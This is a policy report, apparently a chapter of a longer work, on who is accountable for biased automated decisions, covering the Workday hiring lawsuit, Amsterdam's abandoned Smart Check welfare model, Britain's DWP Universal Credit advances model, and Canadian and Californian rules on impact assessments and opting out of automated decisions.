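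Under the ruling, Workday would not be liable if its software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen. Likewise, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age and rejected the oldest. The court let the case continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software itself took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

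In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin went further under California law and held that a vendor is directly liable for its own part in regulated hiring activities. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on allegations that Workday had "designed, developed, maintained, and controlled" the tools from its California headquarters. Maintenance includes updates, so a vendor might be liable for them as well as for the original design. New York's law makes only the employer responsible for the audit, but under these rulings both the employer and the vendor could be sued.

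The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley's case in 2024, but in September 2025, after an executive order from President Trump, it told its staff to close all investigations based on disparate impact. This has also made private suits more important, since workers can still sue on that basis themselves.

### One practice or many

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result wasn't a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically.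 Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. More than 15,000 people have joined the action.

The order decided only that these people should hear about the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard a "low bar", since the judge mainly had to decide whether the allegations of a shared practice were plausible. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the collective and refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

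Much of the case depends on whether the people the software screened, over six years and at hundreds of employers, faced the same practice. Workday argues that they did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the suit.

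The tools also changed. Workday got Spotlight and Fetch by buying HiredScore in 2024, more than three years into the period. In 2025 it tried to keep people screened by HiredScore out of the collective, but HR Dive reported that Lin ordered it to also list the customers that had enabled those features. Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, objects in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that Lin refers to a single "AI recommendation system" for most of her opinion without defining it.

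Lin answered in 2025 that the members need only be alike in the way that matters to the claim. They say biased recommendations made them compete on unequal terms, an injury that does not depend on their qualifications or on whether they would have got the job. Employers that never switched on the AI are excluded by definition. On uneven effects, she compared the case to one against the retailer Costco over promotions. A nationwide analysis was appropriate there because top management set the promotion practices, even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination. She left Workday free to prove later that its system doesn't operate in a unified way.

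The comparison with Costco fits differences in employers' settings better than differences between versions. If the same model scores everyone, an employer's cut-off changes who gets an interview but not whether the scores are biased. A new version can change the scores themselves. Combining versions in one analysis could make a fair version look biased or hide the bias in another, as in the table of the two employers. Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight look even less like one practice, since different companies trained them on different data.

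However, Workday chose which products to sell and when to change them, and applicants cannot see which version scored them, or whether any did. If the court required separate proof for each version and employer from the start, a provider that updated often would be harder to sue than one that never did. Individual cases would be impractical for most people because proving a statistical disparity is expensive. It would be fairer to group applicants by tool and by period between major updates, then test each group for a disparity. Individual questions, such as whether someone was qualified, could wait until the court considered damages, as Lin has suggested.

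This would take data that the plaintiffs don't have. Their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not record it. Lin had suggested using graduation years as a substitute. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data and so does not have to hand it over, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she also let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected that data to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied.

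Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS. The difference gives companies a reason to run any testing the law doesn't require through their lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues recommend. Such tests may still lead a company to fix its model, but applicants and regulators won't see the results.

Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If rejection were equally common with and without the AI, that would count against the claim that the AI caused it. But most job applications fail anyway, and these applications came from people who joined a lawsuit because they kept being rejected. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at the same employers before and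 after the feature was switched on, and again after each major update. That would require recording each applicant's age and which version of the tool scored them.

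## Welfare fraud models in Amsterdam and Britain: fairness tested in live use

Amsterdam and the British government each built a model in-house to flag suspicious benefit claims, so each was both provider and deployer. Amsterdam tried its model, Smart Check, on live applications in 2023, found signs of bias and abandoned it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found disparities between groups, but kept using its model.

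MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated Smart Check together. The city gave them several versions of the model and ran tests for them on personal data that it could not legally share. The story appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and most of the error figures are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

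### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and, if it looks suspicious, passes it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to take over the first check so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

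Amsterdam's officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

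The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights before launch. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

### The first bias and the correction

In 2022 Amsterdam tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

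Whether a model is fair depends on how one counts its mistakes. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

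The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By the last measure in the table, though, the model was harder on Dutch applicants, since flags against them were more often mistaken. A simple equation connects the measures:

Share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

For non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% × 33.3% gives 17.7%. If the city makes the share wrongly flagged equal for both groups but still flags one group more often, flags against that group must be wrong less often. The groups then remain unequal on the other two measures in the equation. Technical improvements cannot settle which of these inequalities matters most.

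To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. In an invented example, past investigators had judged 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 50 of 100 Western applicants worth investigating, or 55% overall. Each of the 60 counts as 55 ÷ 60, or about 0.92 of a case, and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 45 ÷ 40, or about 1.13. For Western applicants, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 55%, so the training data give the model less basis for treating inputs associated with foreign nationality as signs of error.

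On past applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and in the city's tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model was still as likely as before to wrongly flag men, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model with equal results for migrants overall could still discriminate against migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

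### What the live pilot found

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The journalists also found more wrong flags among applicants with children, a group the city had not checked. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating.

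The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists have the stronger evidence on performance because they published counts of right and wrong flags that the city had supplied. Neither side had an ideal comparison because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

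"Inconclusive" may be a reasonable description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of 22%. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The pilot was too small to measure differences of this size well, so it could not have shown that the model was fair either.

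Nobody has established why the correction failed. Part of the problem was that the training data came from people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. Staff had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports thinks that this is why the model flagged too many people, and that a higher threshold would have fixed the problem. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation, so the model may have learned the staff's habits along with the signs of real errors.

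The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but a change in who applies can produce one. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flags 20% of people with several registered addresses and 5% of people with one. In the past data, 40% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had several addresses, so the model wrongly flagged 11% of each group and passed the test. Among new applicants, 60% of the Dutch and still 40% of the non-Dutch have several addresses. The model now wrongly flags 14% of Dutch applicants and 11% of non-Dutch applicants, although its parameters are the same. Reweighting balances the groups' error rates only for the mix of people in the data used.

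The city could have found this out with less risk by running the corrected model silently on new applications, as Mass General Brigham did with its sepsis model, and having experts check a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases.

### Who stopped it, and why

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, refused, and told the city council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. The city had made preventing unintended discrimination a condition of continuing, and the team could not say with certainty that the model met it. Groot Wassink later said that if the pilot had shown enormous bias, he "would have found it very difficult to justify". De Zwart had recommended stopping earlier in November, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

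Groot Wassink could act quickly because the city owned the model and no contract or existing service depended on it. The city council agreed with him the following April. Council members had first heard of the project in March 2023, after years of work, and were told about the pilot but not given a vote on it. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The decision returned the first check to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that this was also a choice, and that it left bias in place. He is right, but the pilot gave the city no good reason to think Smart Check would reduce that bias. The stronger criticism is that the city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases and then postponed it several times.

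### The clients' council

In March 2022, before the first bias test, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives, had told the city to stop the experiment. Its members thought the experiment infringed citizens' fundamental rights. They argued that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to specific inputs, such as year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control.

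The city removed age and some other inputs and carried on. This answered the complaint about age but not the objection of principle. In the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city argued that the model was proportionate because a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations and fewer wrongful payments, and staff would make every decision. That argument depends on a benefit that the journalists did not find in the pilot. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists these advantages.

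De Zwart shared the council's view and questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) makes a similar case against risk profiling in general, arguing that it undermines the presumption of innocence and is often too secret for people to challenge. Better safeguards may not win over benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

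This objection to profiling also applies to caseworkers, who judge people by their characteristics too. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the advisory council, agreed that the old system also discriminated. A consistent objector would have to prefer checking everyone, as the city did until 2007 by visiting every applicant at home, or choosing people at random, which would investigate more innocent people for each error found. Still, the council was right that the city had to decide whether such profiling was acceptable before asking how to make it fair. The council could only advise, and the city government later repealed the by-law that had established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

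### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP's model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

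The public learned about the model slowly. *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, reported that DWP had refused several requests for information before a National Audit Office report confirmed in July 2022 that it was using machine learning. DWP then mentioned a fairness analysis in an annual report but did not publish the results. Public Law Project later obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and that DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias.

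DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) assesses the model's fairness for the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in each group and how often staff then declined their requests, the outcome DWP counts as a correct referral. A value of 2 means that a group was twice as likely as the comparison group to have the outcome being measured.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
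|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred claimants aged 66 and over 49 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but the older group made up 0.1% of the data. DWP treats a group's results as good when the ratios for referrals and for fraud found are both above 1 or both below 1, because the model is then referring more people where staff find more fraud. It accepted the results for couples and for people who reported an illness on this test. It conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for people over 44, and promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

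Amsterdam's measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, would give a less favourable result. DWP did not publish the share of referrals that staff declined, but if it was 30% for each comparison group, non-UK nationals would be wrongly referred 2.3 times as often as UK nationals, and people aged 55 to 65 would be wrongly referred 3.3 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. Couples would be wrongly referred about 10% more often than single claimants, even though DWP rated their result as good. The model refers couples slightly less often, but its referrals of them are much less likely to be correct.

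The assessment could not cover race, sex or disability because too few of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's optional equality questions. DWP requires at least 70% of a group to have answered them.

### The defence that staff decide

DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard". The reviewing employee does not see the risk score or know that the model made the referral. The employee also receives some low-risk requests chosen at random. These are better protections than telling staff not to trust the model too much. DWP adds that legitimate claimants whom the model refers typically wait one extra day, and that someone whose request is declined can ask again.

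Human review can correct a wrong referral, but only after the claimant has been checked, so it does not even out how often different groups are checked. A day's delay does little harm to most people, but more to someone with no money for food. DWP also judges the model against staff decisions and trains it on the outcomes of past requests. If staff wrongly decline more requests from one group, the model's referrals of that group will look more accurate than they are, and retraining may reinforce the error. The random low-risk cases help DWP find fraud the model missed, but the same staff judge them.

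In August 2024 the Public Law Project (2024) sent DWP a formal letter on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity, arguing that using automation to select advance requests for checking was unlawful. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, ended its inquiry without further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA saw classified evidence from DWP that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This is only partly reassuring, because Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often. The IMA also concluded that EU citizens faced no greater risk of disadvantage, which could be true even if other foreign nationals did. Outsiders cannot check the evidence.

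### Who can stop the British model

The two bodies measured similar things but used the results differently.

| | Amsterdam | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | Wrong flags by group, for the model and for caseworkers | Referrals and refusals by group, for the model |
| Saw the results | City politicians, and journalists who also received the model | At first only DWP, later MPs and the public |
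| Outcome | The alderman ended the pilot | DWP kept the model and promised to retrain it |

In its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP says that it retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. But DWP withholds the version number, architecture and training data, saying that publishing them could help fraudsters. As with New York's bias audits, outsiders therefore cannot tell which version a fairness result describes. The record still relied on figures for the year to March 2025, so it offered no evidence that retraining had reduced the disparities. Secrecy about fraud models is also common across the British government. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that the Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2026 that only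 11 of the government's 125 published algorithm records mentioned fraud.

Stopping an established service is harder than ending a pilot. DWP says that without the model it would have to either do nothing about fraud or demand evidence from everyone, and that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random check. But according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. DWP credited its wider controls with preventing much more fraud, but did not say what the model cost.

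Amsterdam required evidence that its model did not discriminate, and stopped using the model when it could not get that evidence. DWP still uses its model despite knowing of disparities it considers worth correcting, because it judges the concerns to be minimal. It built the model, chose the fairness test and interpreted the results. MPs can question the department, but DWP decides whether to suspend the model unless a court or new legislation intervenes. The department could make its promise to retrain the model more credible by publishing the level of disparity at which it would suspend it and letting someone outside the fraud team decide whether the retrained version has met the standard.

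## Canada and California: impact assessments and the right to refuse an automated decision

Canadian federal departments have less freedom than DWP to decide how they assess their systems and what they publish. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires them to complete a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before they use software to make or support decisions about people. California now requires assessments from private companies. Unlike Canada's rules, California's also let people refuse some automated decisions in advance.

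### How the Canadian questionnaire works

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It doesn't bind provinces or private companies. *SCITUS* (2026), a study of Canadian AI rules, notes that Canada still has no comprehensive federal AI law, because the bill meant to create one died in January 2025.

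Within the institutions it covers, the directive applies to more systems than New York's audit law does. It covers any system that gives an official a score, summary or recommendation about a person, even if the official makes the final decision. It also covers simple rule-based software and pilots that affect real people. A Canadian federal pilot like Amsterdam's would have needed a published assessment before it began.

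The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk. The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Another 41 questions ask what the department is doing about the risks, and produce a mitigation score of at most 77. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* combines the two as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of the maximum (61 points or fewer), the current score equals the raw score.
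- If it is 80% or more (at least 62 points), the department deducts 15% from the raw score.

The current score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the system falls into. The duties in this table appear in both the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and the revision set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

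| | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | Little or none, brief | Moderate, probably reversible | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Expert review, published before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | Only a person | Only a person |
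| Explanation | General, on a website | Also to each person refused | Also to each person refused | Also to each person refused |
| Approval from above the programme's own head | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2023 text required departments to tell people in advance about a system only at Level II or above, and the revision extended this to Level I. At every level, departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision, and the revision added that the ways to do so should be timely, effective and easy to use.

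### Scoring a benefits system before and after a change

Suppose a federal department pays a supplement to people with high heating costs. Version 1 of its software estimates how complicated each application is, so that officers can deal with the simple ones first. Officers decide every case. Version 2, trained on past decisions and connected to tax records, recommends approval or refusal. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are real.

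| Area | Maximum | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, such as the reasons for automating | 22 | 9 | 12 |
| System, such as its capabilities and who built it | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Algorithm, such as whether it can explain its outputs | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact on people's rights, health and finances | 52 | 16 | 29 |
| Data, such as the use of personal information | 55 | 28 | 31 |
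| Raw impact score | 169 | 68 | 98 |

Version 1 has a mitigation score of 50, so it gets no deduction. Its 68 points are 40% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. Version 2's 98 points are 58%, which puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision and the department's top official must approve the system.

The department has improved its safeguards in the meantime, and version 2's mitigation score is 61. With one more point, perhaps for consulting another group of claimants, it would qualify for the deduction:

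98 − (0.15 × 98) = 83.3, and 83.3 ÷ 169 ≈ 49%

Version 2 would then be at Level II, where the directive would let it refuse applications without a person making the final decision. The extra consultation might be worthwhile, but it is a poor reason to drop human review of that decision. A safer rule would let mitigation reduce the paperwork while still requiring a person to make the final decision.

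A more basic weakness is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but for the risk questions it means that an unknown risk counts as a low one. A department that bought its model from a vendor and knows little about it could get a lower impact level than one that investigated thoroughly.

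Moving from version 1 to version 2 counts as a significant modification because it upgrades what the software can do. Using the same software for another benefit or a different group of claimants would also count. The department must complete a new assessment and may also have to revise its privacy and security assessments, its legal advice and its analysis of how the system affects different groups, including by gender, age and disability. The new impact level determines the expert review, staff training and approval that version 2 needs.

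Retraining version 1 on last year's applications would not count if it didn't significantly affect how the software works. The department itself decides whether it does, so a series of small retrainings could add up to a large change, as in the Fibresolve example. The directive requires scheduled reviews, which should catch some of this, but it sets no interval. The government advises reviewing more often where a system affects many people, has a high impact level or operates in fast-changing conditions.

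The 2023 text made departments obtain and keep every released version of the proprietary software they used for decisions, and the revision extended this to all software components. This requirement would help an investigator more than the better-known ones. If a department also kept the inputs, someone could run a disputed application through the version used to decide it. The plaintiffs suing Workday have no comparable requirement to rely on.

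### What departments have published

Canadian federal departments had published 18 impact assessments when The Conversation's article *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* appeared. By August 2024 they had published 22, nearly half of them concerning the immigration department, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* by the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group.

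Comparing these totals with the register of AI systems that the government released in November 2025 would exaggerate how many assessments are missing. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 registered systems at 42 institutions. Some 44% were still in development, and 86% were for internal use, often for jobs such as translation or document search that involve no decisions about people. Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many of the 409 the directive covers. The law professor Scassa had suggested in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the register link to each system's assessment, but the fields that Das and colleagues describe include no such link. As with New York's bias audits, outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing assessment breaks the rules.

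Published assessments can also cover low-risk systems that still matter to the people they affect. One system used for Employment Insurance, Canada's main unemployment benefit, looks for claims where recalculating would not change the payment, so that staff can skip them. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, it scored 30 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire and was placed at Level I. That meant no expert review, no analysis of effects on different groups and no notice to claimants. Officers do recalculate if a claimant asks about the file, but claimants who haven't been told about the system have little reason to ask, and one whose claim was wrongly skipped might never find out.

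There is even less evidence that departments update their assessments. The Open Government Portal lists the assessment of the system that sorts visitor visa applications as released in January 2022 and modified in January 2025. For a border agency app that people use to report to officials remotely, the dates are November 2024 and February 2026. Either modification could be a full reassessment or a corrected typing error. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the revised directive, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. That deadline gave them a reason to revisit old assessments. Outsiders could check whether they did if each assessment listed the software version it described, what had changed since the last one and why.

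### California's deadlines

The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its rules on risk assessments and automated decisions in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to companies above certain sizes, including those that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, and protect employees and job applicants as well as customers. Public agencies are exempt, so the rules would not cover a publicly run benefits system like Canada's.

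A company must assess the risks of activities such as selling personal data, processing sensitive data, or using automated technology for a "significant decision", which is one about someone's access to financial services, housing, education, work or health care. It must also assess the risks of training such technology on personal data. But the underlying privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and hospitals hold under federal privacy rules, so the loan model might not need an assessment even though lending decisions count as significant.

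| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| A new activity | Assess it before starting |
| An activity that began before 2026 and continues | Assess it by 31 December 2027 |
| No important change | Review the assessment at least every three years |
| A material change | Update the assessment as soon as feasible, and within 45 calendar days |
| Assessments from 2026 and 2027 | File information about them by 1 April 2028 |
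| The regulator or attorney general asks for the full report | Supply it within 30 calendar days |

A change is material if it creates a new harm to people's privacy, makes a known harm more likely or more serious, or weakens a safeguard. This is a better test for updates than whether the software gained new functions, because a retrained model can do the same job with worse effects. But the company has 45 days after the change to update its assessment, and it can use the new version in the meantime. A large landlord whose software screens 200 rental applications a day could process 9,000 in those 45 days. By contrast, a Canadian department must finish its assessment before the system goes live.

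In California, a company's regular filing reports how many assessments it carried out and what kinds of data they involved, but doesn't include the assessments themselves. An executive attests to the filing under penalty of perjury. An independent regulator can demand the assessments, but applicants and researchers normally won't see them. Canada publishes the content of its assessments but relies on the government to police itself.

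Colorado passed a wider AI law in 2024. It would have required companies to assess high-risk systems every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Companies would also have had to let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations. In August 2025, the legislature postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, which gave legislators another session to rewrite it.

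### Self-graded paperwork, or records others can use

In both Canada and California, the organisation that wants to use a system also assesses it. The American law professor Andrew Selbst warned in 2021 that companies would fit assessments to their own priorities, such as avoiding liability, and do as little as the rules allowed. *Impact assessment in governments*, a Scottish Government review of research on older kinds of assessment, including those for new regulations, environmental plans and health policies, found that officials often did the minimum and sometimes started too late to influence the decision.

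Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that even a conscientious assessor may measure the wrong thing. An "impact" is what an organisation chooses to measure, which can differ from the harm people suffer. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a face recognition system whose accuracy must not differ by more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The system could meet that limit without anyone finding out how repeated misidentification affects people.

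This objection gets some support from the system Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications by risk. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the system's published assessment and expert review with discussions among applicants on Reddit. Applicants swapped stories to work out how officials had reached decisions, and described long waits as a serious harm in themselves. The assessment questionnaire covers how long a decision's effects will last and whether the decision can be reversed, but not the harm from waiting for it. The posts show that a better questionnaire should cover that harm too, although Reddit users are not a representative sample and their posts can't establish that the sorting system caused the delays.

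Defenders of assessments usually reply that even a poor one leaves a record that others can use. Selbst thought assessments worth having partly because they would teach policymakers how companies make these choices. In the study of visa applicants, for example, the researchers could identify what the department had left out only because it had published its answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on a trial in British health care, also defends assessments as a way of turning principles into practice.

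Benoit Deshaies, an official at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, told the World Privacy Forum that the quality of Canada's assessments had risen over five years but remained uneven. IT departments had often written the early ones alone, but lawyers and specialists in the service concerned now take part more often. The secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments also confirm to the secretariat that a system complies.

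The reply is convincing only if somebody outside the organisation can read the record and make the organisation respond. Canada does better at letting outsiders read the record and California does better at enforcement, but neither regime lets a rejected applicant stop a system because its assessment was poor. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) discuss a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José. They consider the most important question to be how organisations respond once they have the evidence.

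### Refusing the decision or challenging it afterwards

The directive gives a Canadian claimant no right to insist that a department handle her case without software. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision, but that person normally sees the system's output. After the decision, the department must tell her how to challenge it, and from Level II upwards it must also explain any refusal. These remedies don't help if the system only puts her at the back of the queue, because there is no refusal to explain and perhaps no decision to challenge.

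California's rules, as adopted, let people refuse some automated decisions in advance. A company must tell people what its automated technology does and how to opt out before using it. If someone opts out before the company has processed their data with the technology, the company may not start. If processing has begun, the company must stop within 15 business days. Companies that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

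The right has large exceptions. It applies only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A company avoids the rule if a person with authority to change the decision understands the software's output and considers it along with other relevant information. A company also doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Other exceptions cover hiring, admission to courses, and the allocation of work and pay, provided the technology works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Someone in Derek Mobley's position might therefore have no right to opt out of screening. The employer would initially decide whether its software met the conditions, and a fairness test from two versions ago would be weak evidence that it did.

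Most companies that can choose will probably offer the appeal, since it costs less. An opt-out requires enough staff to process applications from the beginning, whereas an appeal requires them only for rejected applicants who complain. In practice, this brings California closer to Canada than its opt-out suggests. The difference between an opt-out and an appeal matters to applicants. If the landlord's software wrongly rejects 50 people and five of them appeal, even a perfect reviewer will correct only those five mistakes.

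### What a real alternative requires

To be competent, the person who takes over needs the training and time to judge the case and the authority to depart from the software's answer. They also must not see the score. DWP already hides it from the staff who check requests for advances, and a landlord could do the same for applicants who opt out. This protection is harder to provide in an appeal, because the reviewer starts from a rejection and California's rules require the reviewer to look at the output.

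A human decision isn't necessarily fairer, as Amsterdam found when it tested its caseworkers, so some people would do worse by opting out. The argument for offering the choice is that a person can ask questions and consider facts the software has no input for, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed rent payment. Organisations should therefore monitor human decisions for errors and bias too, and tell people how they compare with automated ones.

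People must also be able to refuse an automated decision without being penalised. California forbids companies to retaliate against people who use their privacy rights, which would rule out charging them a higher rent. Delay is harder to police because the 15-day limit covers only when the software must stop and sets no deadline for a person to decide. If the software answers in a minute and the landlord's staff take three weeks, the flat will have gone to someone else. A regulator could require companies to publish average waiting times for automated and human decisions, and treat a large unexplained gap as a penalty for refusing.

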